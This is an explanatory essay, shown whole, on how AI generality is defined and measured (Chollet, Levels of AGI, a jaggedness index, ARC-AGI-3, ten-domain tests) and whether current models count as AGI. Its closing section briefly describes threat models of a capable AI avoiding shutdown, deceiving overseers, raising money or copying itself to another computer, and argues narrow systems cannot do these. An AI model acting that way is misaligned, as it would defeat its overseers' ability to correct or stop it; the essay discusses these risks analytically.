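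Under Chollet's definition, a model that trained on most of the world's text and can now draft contracts, prove theorems and write software would get little credit for those skills, because it needed so much data to acquire them. That is an odd result if the aim is to find out what a system can do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Chollet says his is one useful definition among many. It is more useful for predicting how a system will handle something new than for listing what it can already do, and people affected by a system have reason to care about both.

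### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, took a more practical approach. They rate a system on performance, meaning its level of capability, and on generality, meaning its breadth at that level. The two ratings form a grid in which a system can be both superhuman and narrow. The placements below date from September 2023, and the team describes them as approximate.

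| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
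| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In 2023, ChatGPT was already competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues put it at level 1 because it was weak at mathematics and unreliable with facts. A system's place in the grid does not depend on whether it is conscious or how people use it. One of the paper's principles is to "focus on potential, not deployment", so a general-purpose model stays in the general column even when a shop uses it only to answer customers.

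The grid is much easier to use than either formula, but Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks make up the general column or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since no person is good at everything. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks, because nobody could list everything a sufficiently general system can do.

The grid's two columns also leave no obvious place for a system that is good at, say, all of medicine. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general. A system enters it by outperforming 90 percent of skilled adults in at least one field while doing at least as well as an unskilled person at nearly everything else. It moves up when it becomes competent at about 20 percent of everyday tasks, and again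 at about 90 percent. The 20 percent figure comes from the rule of thumb that a fifth of skills handles four fifths of situations, so it is a guess at a useful boundary. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also treats generality as a matter of degree in its classification of AI agents.

### The jaggedness index

A single level hides how uneven a system is. Two models might both be competent at most tasks, while one is also brilliant at mathematics and hopeless with pictures. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and a later DeepMind paper proposes a way to put a number on it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, begin by comparing the model with people on each task:

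*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

In this formula *x* is the model's score, μ is the average human score (not an environment, as in Legg and Hutter's formula) and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely human scores spread around the average. A *z* of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. Since a model can be so far ahead of people that one task would swamp the others, they cut off any *z* above a limit *C*, for instance 3, and any below −*C*. The jaggedness index *J* is then the standard deviation of the model's own *z*-scores:

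*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² ]

*N* is the number of tasks, *zᵢ* is the model's score on task *i* after any cut-off, and *z̄* is the average of those scores. If a model is equally far above or below people on every task, *J* is 0.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and the first version of Chollet's ARC. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, where the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its *z* is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC it scored 41 percent, while people averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8, so its *z* is −1.02. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model was in about the top 3 percent in mathematics and the bottom 16 percent in visual reasoning.

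The average of 1.99 and −1.02 is 0.49, and each score is about 1.50 away from it, so *J* is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 on AIME and 75 percent on ARC, which gives *z*-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 and a *J* of 0.91. This newer model is better at both tasks and also more even, because it improved more on the task where the older model was weak.

With two tasks, *J* is always half the gap between the two *z*-scores. The example shows that the gap between mathematics and visual puzzles shrank from about 3.0 standard deviations to 1.8, but it can't show that Gemini became more even overall. If both models had scored −1 on a third task, the older model's index would be 1.41 and the newer one's 1.34, so most of the improvement would disappear. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only to illustrate their method, and suggest that a real profile might use the ten to twenty broad categories found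 in theories of human cognition.

A couple of test results are better evidence of breadth in a person than in a machine. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*. Someone who plays chess brilliantly has probably used general abilities to learn it, and those abilities will help with other things. Chollet points out that this inference fails for machines, which can reach the same skill in a way that helps with nothing else. To measure how broad a system is, testers need to use many kinds of task, including some its developers didn't expect.

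### Which tasks, and compared with whom

The choice of tasks alone can determine how a system is rated. Suppose someone rates Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten tasks and calls it an expert if it outperforms 90 percent of the comparison group on at least eight. It passes easily if eight of the tasks resemble AIME, but doesn't even rate as average if eight resemble ARC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim usually chooses the set. People can also enlarge or shrink it after seeing the results. The paper adds that this doesn't make the results false. A system can do expert work across a wide range of paid jobs whether or not anyone calls it general.

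A different set of tasks could make people look narrow. Chollet gives the example of finding the shortest route through a set of points. People quickly find a nearly optimal route when there are few points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. He compares this to the human body, which can run, climb and swim but can't survive in most of the universe. He concludes that "general" can only mean general over some range of tasks, and that human tasks are the sensible range to use because we care about them and know how to judge them. This is his main disagreement with Legg and Hutter, who sought a scale that did not depend on people.

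The comparison group matters just as much. A model that writes mediocre software would outperform nearly everyone in a random sample of adults, since most adults can't program, but it might outperform only a third of professional programmers. In that case it would fall short of "competent" in the Levels of AGI grid, which compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. Levels of AGI doesn't always follow this rule. It rates DALL-E 2 as an expert because the model makes better pictures than most people can draw, but most people are not skilled illustrators.

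The Gemini example also mixes comparison groups. Its mathematics scores compare the models with experts who took a demanding competition, while its visual reasoning scores compare them with people in general. Most adults would get very few AIME questions right, so both models would probably reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics if compared with adults in general. Reaching that limit would raise the index from 1.50 to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.91 to 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, without any change in the models' abilities.

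In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) try to settle both choices in advance. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. They propose testing each faculty with several kinds of task that developers haven't seen, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile shows what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work, however well it did on the others. Good tests don't yet exist for every faculty, and the biggest gaps include learning, attention and social cognition.

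Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the system. A model with a web browser and a calculator can do more than the same model without them, and Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the model with its tools because that is what people will use. They admit that, awkwardly, the model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The jaggedness example instead compares a model without tools to people without tools.

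### How the measures rank a specialist and a generalist

How broad AlphaFold and Gemini 3 Pro appear depends heavily on the measure. Nobody has calculated most of these scores, but the definitions make the likely ranking fairly clear.

| Measure | AlphaFold | Gemini 3 Pro | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's sum | Close to zero, because it can do almost nothing in simple environments | Much higher, because it can spot simple patterns in many kinds of task | Gemini 3 Pro |
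| Chollet's efficiency | None for the finished program, which can't learn new tasks | Some, because it can learn a new puzzle from a few examples | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman, narrow | General, at whatever level it reaches on most tasks | Neither: they are in different columns |
| Jaggedness index | Depends on the number of tasks | 0.91 on two tasks | Depends on the tasks |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 75 percent of the ARC puzzles, but its advantage over AlphaFold on Chollet's measure is less certain than that score suggests. Developers have had years to train models on similar puzzles, and Chollet would count that training as experience. AlphaFold has no comparable ability, since it can only respond to a new input by predicting another protein's shape.

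A specialist's jaggedness index can fall as more tasks it fails are added to its profile. If AlphaFold scored 3 on predicting protein shapes and −3 on everything else, its index would be 3, the highest possible, in a profile of two tasks. With ten tasks it would fall to 1.80, and with a hundred to about 0.60, because the system would be almost uniformly bad. AlphaFold would then count as "smoother" than Gemini 3 Pro was on its two tasks. Morris and colleagues recommend looking at a model's general level of ability alongside its peaks, which here would show that AlphaFold's low index on the hundred tasks comes from failing 99 of them.

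## Whether current systems are narrow

Most AI systems in everyday use are narrow. A bank's credit-scoring model estimates how likely applicants are to repay a loan, a spam filter sorts email and a streaming service's recommendation system picks what to suggest next. None of them can do the others' tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender argues that using one name for protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, when "these are all separate systems" and each is purpose-built.

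That description fits task-specific systems well, but it fits the few general-purpose models badly, and the dispute is about those models. OpenAI describes one model, Astra, filling in online forms, updating customer records, drafting research summaries, analysing scientific data, and building and testing a website. Axios reports that, according to the company, Astra can also lay out a printed circuit board, animate a car transmission and draft a tax return. But a list of successes can't show how a model performs on tasks its developers didn't prepare it for, so researchers have tried to test that separately.

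### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize foundation has developed Chollet's grid puzzles into a series of tests. In the third, ARC-AGI-3, the player faces unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's own software, both on games that the foundation keeps off its public list.

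The two set-ups differ in what Astra can remember during a game. A game takes many separate requests to the model, and the software around the model (the "harness") controls what carries over from one request to the next. The standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote. The other harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning, and it condensed long conversations to fit within the model's input limit.

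Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, and at least 96.7 percent with the other harness. This suggests that Astra lost most of its marks because it lost track of its earlier reasoning, and few because it couldn't understand the games. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000.

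ARC Prize reports both figures because they measure different things. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher figure is more useful for judging what Astra can do in practice, since customers use the model with OpenAI's software.

ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level of each game was the median number of actions among the players who finished. This is a fairly demanding baseline because it leaves out the players who gave up. With its maker's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even when it solved the games.

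This result is hard to reconcile with the view that Astra is narrow in competence. A chess engine could not play an unfamiliar game at all. However, counting actions measures only the experience Astra needed within each game. Chollet's definition of intelligence would also count Astra's enormous training beforehand.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had said from the start that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system had reached AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas someone learning to manage a shop has to deal with customers who change their minds and conflicting goals, and may never find out whether a different decision would have been better.

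### A test of ten kinds of ability

Another approach is to list the main human mental abilities and check a system for each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on mental tests. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total score.

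| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speaking | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

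Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as putting a short list of nonsense words into alphabetical order or remembering what someone said yesterday. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of the time were narrower than well-educated people overall, but far better at some specific tasks.

They also warn that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses, which they call a "capability contortion". A model that stores no lasting memories can seem to have them if software feeds it long records of earlier work. In their view, this is expensive and fails when a task builds on weeks of experience. Such help can work well over shorter periods. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra did far better when software preserved its earlier reasoning. Whether the help should count depends partly on whether one wants to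 know what the model can do with it or without it.

No official scores exist for 2026 models. The project website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 percent figure is for a model more than a year old and is not a measure of Astra.

An average also treats very different systems as equals. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that it lets excellence in one domain make up for complete failure in another. He proposes using a family of averages instead:

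*M*ₚ = [ (1/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*ᵖ ]^(1/*p*)

Here *sᵢ* is the score in domain *i*, *n* is the number of domains, and *p* sets how much strengths can offset weaknesses. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. At *p* = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean (multiply the *n* scores and take the *n*th root). With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which lets strengths offset weaknesses even less.

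A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. All three are 50 for a system that scores 50 in both domains. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and gets 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5.

Fourati's general point is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues make it themselves. They say a system with a total of 90 percent and a zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. The figure of 24 percent is less convincing. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With one zero among ten domains, making that number 100 times smaller cuts the same model's geometric mean by 37 percent.

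Fourati supports his measure by noting that it gives GPT-5 a score of 24 percent, which is closer than the ordinary average to the model's scores of roughly 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-2 scores depend on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and percentages on unrelated scales can agree by accident.

A system with a severe weakness might still have general intelligence. In a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, the commenter David Duffy compared the failings of language models with neurological conditions, including Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. People with such conditions may need a lot of help, but few would say they lack general intelligence.

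### Whether one ability lies behind many scores

If skill at one task usually comes with skill at others, testers can predict more from a limited set of tests. People's skills do tend to go together in this way, a pattern described by the general factor *g*. Several groups have looked for a similar pattern in AI models by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how its benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 for those in the same category. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

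Another method is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. If all *k* benchmarks correlate with one another equally, at *r*, the best combination accounts for this share of the variation:

share = [ 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* ] / *k*

If four benchmarks are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains only a quarter of the variance in their scores. With a correlation of 0.90, it explains about 92 percent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that share for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. For people, the share is typically 40 to 60 percent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a share of about half for AI models, using a larger and more varied set of benchmarks than Krakauer.

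These figures probably exaggerate how closely the abilities are connected. Newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children of different ages because both increase with age, although neither affects the other. Epoch AI and Krakauer both acknowledge this problem.

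Krakauer also found that the share fell to 64 percent after September 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. He interprets this as growing specialisation, which may be right, but the figure comes from only four models, and he says he has too little data to confirm the change.

Models that scored high on Epoch AI's second component were better than expected at carrying out computer tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the article calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models equally good at mathematics.

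The article gives two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat better evidence.

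Current models can do many tasks whichever explanation is right, but the two explanations lead to different expectations about tasks nobody has trained them for. In a deep world, a model that is good at law, chemistry and programming will probably learn a new field easily. In a contingent world, it could fail badly as soon as it faces unfamiliar tasks.

There is evidence of such failures in models that do well on standard benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and then gave ten leading models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without going back to boxes already ruled out. In one condition of this test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also received the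 same information as text.

The 11 people in the study made different mistakes from the models. They had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and did almost perfectly once they could look this up. The models had access to the full history throughout but still struggled to use it when it came as images. On text versions of the tests, the best models equalled or beat the people. All ten models are older than Astra, so the study is better evidence of the pattern of strengths and weaknesses in recent models than of the limits of the newest.

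Results also depend a lot on the details of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no marks for adapting to unstated rules. Their example of such a task is the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which the rule for matching cards changes without warning. But Haznitrama and colleagues found that models came closest to human performance on a version of this test.

### The newest models at work

The latest models remain uneven. In a September comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. These differences are small, and both systems are extremely capable.

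Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead the index, but neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong gave them and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six passed. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises an earlier round in October, which used 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The verdict on whether AI could automate Epoch AI's work was "not yet".

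The tests come from one small research organisation, so they can't establish how well models perform in other workplaces. But they show that a model can top an index of dozens of benchmarks without doing a job as well as a competent colleague. The models are also improving quickly. Mantell and Stewart also report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

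A broader test of professional work gave similar results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology, chip design and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate, so first place doesn't mean the model is equally useful across the economy. Still, a system that can compete in all 11 fields is not narrow in the way a spam filter is.

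### "They only predict the next word"

Some people think that no test could show this, because of how language models work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A language model does only one thing, which is to predict the next word.
2. A system that does only one thing is narrow.
3. So a language model is narrow, whatever it appears to do.

The argument uses "one thing" to mean the form of the output in its first premise and the range of problems the system can solve in its second. Someone who communicates only by typing does one thing in the first sense, pressing keys, but may be writing a novel, a tax return or a proof. Whether a system is narrow depends on how many kinds of problem it can solve by producing words.

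Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took this view in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema. They pointed out that the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was very slow by modern standards but could already run many kinds of program. The models likewise had many faults, they wrote, but the key property of generality had "already been achieved".

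Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language should have this effect because it is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, though, language and reasoning can be separate, since some who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't divide the two so cleanly. They can also use other software for tasks they do badly.

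The first premise is also out of date. Models still produce one token at a time, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, so models are no longer trained only to predict what a human author would have written next.

A subtler version of the argument is that models do many things but that this is not evidence of intelligence. In *AI and the human mind* (2026), a letter to Nature, Alfredo Vannacci notes that nobody yet knows how human minds produce behaviour, whereas engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, which is statistical prediction of tokens. He thinks this principle explains what the models do without assuming that they understand.

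That explanation leaves out a lot. Developers who know how a model was trained still have to test it to find out whether it can prove a theorem or find its way through a maze. Nor would a complete account of how neurons work show that people aren't intelligent. Vannacci's objection is about why a system behaves as it does, but breadth depends on how many kinds of problem the system can solve, even if prediction explains every one of its answers.

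### The argument that AGI is already here

Vannacci was replying to the most prominent academic argument that AGI exists. In February 2026, Nature published a commentary by four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Their argument is roughly this:

1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, with real skill in each area.
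2. We judge whether other people have it from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines in the same way, and ask no more of them than of an individual person.
4. By that standard, current language models perform well enough.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

For the fourth premise, they rely on three increasingly demanding levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in the university's account of their work. They judged that the best models had already reached the first two. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 study by other researchers at the university, people who chatted by text with both GPT-4.5 and a human took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. The second is expert performance, including gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary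 scientific discovery, which they don't require because very few people achieve it.

Chen and colleagues spend much of the commentary arguing that general intelligence does not require knowing everything, being good at every task, or being free of false memories and biases, since no person meets those standards. They add that general intelligence comes in degrees, so that children, average adults and Einstein all have it. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do, too".

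Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the commentary at length, and several philosophers objected in the comments. Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence. A machine could pass any written test by looking up its answers in a table that lists a good reply to every possible typed question, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that such a table might be larger than the visible universe. He argues that how a system produces its answers is also relevant evidence, and that when we judge a person by their answers, we already know that they have a human brain.

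Like the Chinese room, the table is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but it is a weaker reason to call actual models narrow. An imaginary table that could answer everything would have very broad abilities, whether or not it was intelligent. A real table could only contain replies that someone had prepared, so testers can check how far a model resembles one by giving it problems that are new to it. In one such test, ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games as it played.

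Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require agency, meaning the ability to form new goals in new situations and adapt while pursuing them. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't start anything unprompted, but reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that gives accurate answers only when asked. Conner thought they had asserted the point without arguing for it.

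The reply is reasonable if the question is what a model can do when asked, since breadth and autonomy are different properties. But some definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter, require autonomy, and the oracle would not meet them. More recent evidence also bears on autonomy. Players of ARC-AGI-3 are not told the goal, so Astra had to work it out for itself, although a person had set it the task of playing.

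The commentary's weakest argument is that general intelligence doesn't require a body. Chen and colleagues say that requiring one reflects a bias towards humans, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by the tasks humans can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so they can't dismiss such tasks as irrelevant without changing the definition. Conner added that Hawking did have a body, and acted in the world with help from technology.

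How much this matters depends on what counts as a "cognitive" task. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure mental ability. A definition that required repairing a boiler or looking after a toddler would exclude any model that works only through a computer, though it would still be odd to call that model narrow.

The last main objection is that language models are inefficient learners. Chen and colleagues reply that someone who took ten years to become a chess master is as good as someone who took one. Elisa Freschi answers that the gap between a child and a language model is far greater. A child learns to speak from a small fraction of the text a model needs, which suggests the two are doing different things. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher quoted by Musser, thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would reason better.

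Both sides have a point because one is discussing what a system can already do and the other how efficiently it learns new things. You can use a chess master's record to predict how well the master will play tomorrow, but not how long the master would take to learn the violin. Training on vast amounts of text can make a model good at many tasks, but needing so much data may be a serious handicap for work with little written record.

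### The best case for each verdict

Few people who follow the field would now say that the leading models can do only a small family of tasks, but some still call them specialised. In late 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun rejected the idea of general intelligence altogether, saying that even human intelligence is highly specialised. He has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that people and animals gain from experience, and that training on more text won't supply it.

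The strongest evidence that current systems are narrow is the contingent explanation of benchmark scores. If developers have to train each skill separately, a general-purpose model is closer to a large bundle of specialists than to an all-round intellect, and its abilities will not extend beyond its training. That would matter to anyone relying on it for an unusual task. But one system with thousands of skills is not narrow AI in the ordinary sense, and if people are specialised too, the word "narrow" no longer distinguishes machines from us. Chen and colleagues say the view that nobody has general intelligence is coherent, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

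A second group regards current models as general-purpose but short of AGI. It includes ARC Prize and Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales. Walsh told the Australian magazine Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that testers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and he added that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence. A November 2026 forecast by Shane Legg implies a similar view. According to Digg, he gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI" arriving before 2028.

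This position fits the test results best if AGI means matching people at nearly everything. Models have beaten most people at learning new games and at many professional tasks. But recent models did badly at simple tasks with pictures, and none of the six that Epoch AI tried could replace its staff.

Those who say AGI has arrived can accept all of these results. Their best argument is that nobody applies such a strict test to people. Most adults would fail most of the professional tasks in Kan and colleagues' test, and many would struggle in a research job at Epoch AI, yet we don't doubt their general intelligence. If a model has a few surprising gaps but does more kinds of intellectual work than any one person, it seems unfair to count only the gaps.

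Some people in the industry have reached the same conclusion for different reasons. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", citing Astra's ability to operate a computer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both companies stand to profit if investors agree. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. This financial interest is a reason to rely on the academic argument and the test results instead of the announcements, but it doesn't make the announcements false.

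Others think the question has no clear answer. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both of OpenAI's definitions of AGI. She argued that the charter's phrase "economically valuable work" depends on what labour markets reward and leaves out things such as care and ethical judgement. The phrase "generally smarter than humans", she argued, leaves unclear which humans are meant, at which tasks, and with which tools. She called AGI "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that AGI is "sort of" here.

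Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" itself has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that attempts to define it usually depend on an equally unclear idea of human intelligence. She is also sceptical of attempts to build a general learning algorithm, because researchers have often treated a large dataset or a varied set of tasks as proof of generality. These are good reasons to distrust a single score or a dramatic announcement. But people can still count the kinds of task a model does, and compare that number with a spam filter's, without agreeing on what intelligence is.

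### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* used several definitions of AGI to test the claim that generative AI systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it found that the claim held only under definitions based on performance. The claim failed under those based on a profile of mental abilities or on efficiency in learning new skills, and there was too little evidence to decide under those based on economic value. Newer models would do better on some of these definitions, but the definitions still measure different things.

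| What "AGI" requires | Do current models qualify? | What evidence would help |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all human cognitive tasks, at the level of an individual person (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, according to Chen and colleagues | Tests on ordinary tasks that developers haven't prepared for |
| Full marks in all ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 did not; no official scores for newer models | The same tests on the models of 2026 |
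| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | ARC Prize does not claim so, despite Astra's results in games | Tests in open-ended situations |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, autonomously (OpenAI's charter) | Disputed | Comparisons with employees in many occupations |

The third column lists factual questions, all of which research can make progress on. One of the most important is how well a model does on a really new task, because the answer would help decide between the deep and contingent explanations. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

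Testing can't show which row of the table gives the right meaning of "AGI". ARC Prize's definition considers how efficiently a system learns and Chen and colleagues' does not, so the same scores can lead to different verdicts. Testers can check part of Walsh's prediction by looking for something that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If they find an example, people will still have to decide whether one such failure, or ten, rules out calling Astra AGI.

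## What follows, and what does not, when a system really is narrow

Whether or not Astra counts as an AGI, most AI systems in use do one task or a few related ones, and people often take that as a reason not to worry about them. Rolfsen's remark that Deep Blue will never enslave anyone because it only knows how to play chess is an example. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. A narrow system acts only within its task.
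2. It can do only limited harm within one task.
3. People can test it on the whole of that task.
4. So it is safe.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Limited harm may still be unacceptable, and being able to test a system fully protects nobody unless someone runs the test and the system passes. Adding conditions would easily fix both gaps, but a more serious problem is that each premise is true of only some narrow systems.

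### Acting only within the task

The first premise is mostly right about systems that are narrow in competence. A chess engine can only choose legal moves, so it can't bribe its opponent or disable its off switch. It also has no information about people or switches, so it couldn't work out that doing either would help it win. Russell's argument that a capable system would tend to avoid shutdown depends on the system having some information about shutdown and some action that could prevent it, and AlphaFold has neither.

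Narrowness is therefore good evidence against the kind of disaster Bostrom warned about. A system would have to combine knowledge of people, institutions and software to deceive its overseers, raise money or copy itself to another computer. A system without knowledge of the wider world can't plan these actions, and it doesn't gain that knowledge by getting better at its own task. AlphaZero plays chess far better than Deep Blue did, but it has no more knowledge of the computer it runs on.

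The premise doesn't apply to products that are narrow only in use, such as the shop's returns assistant. Anyone who relies on the premise needs to know what the underlying model can do, as well as what the shop uses it for.

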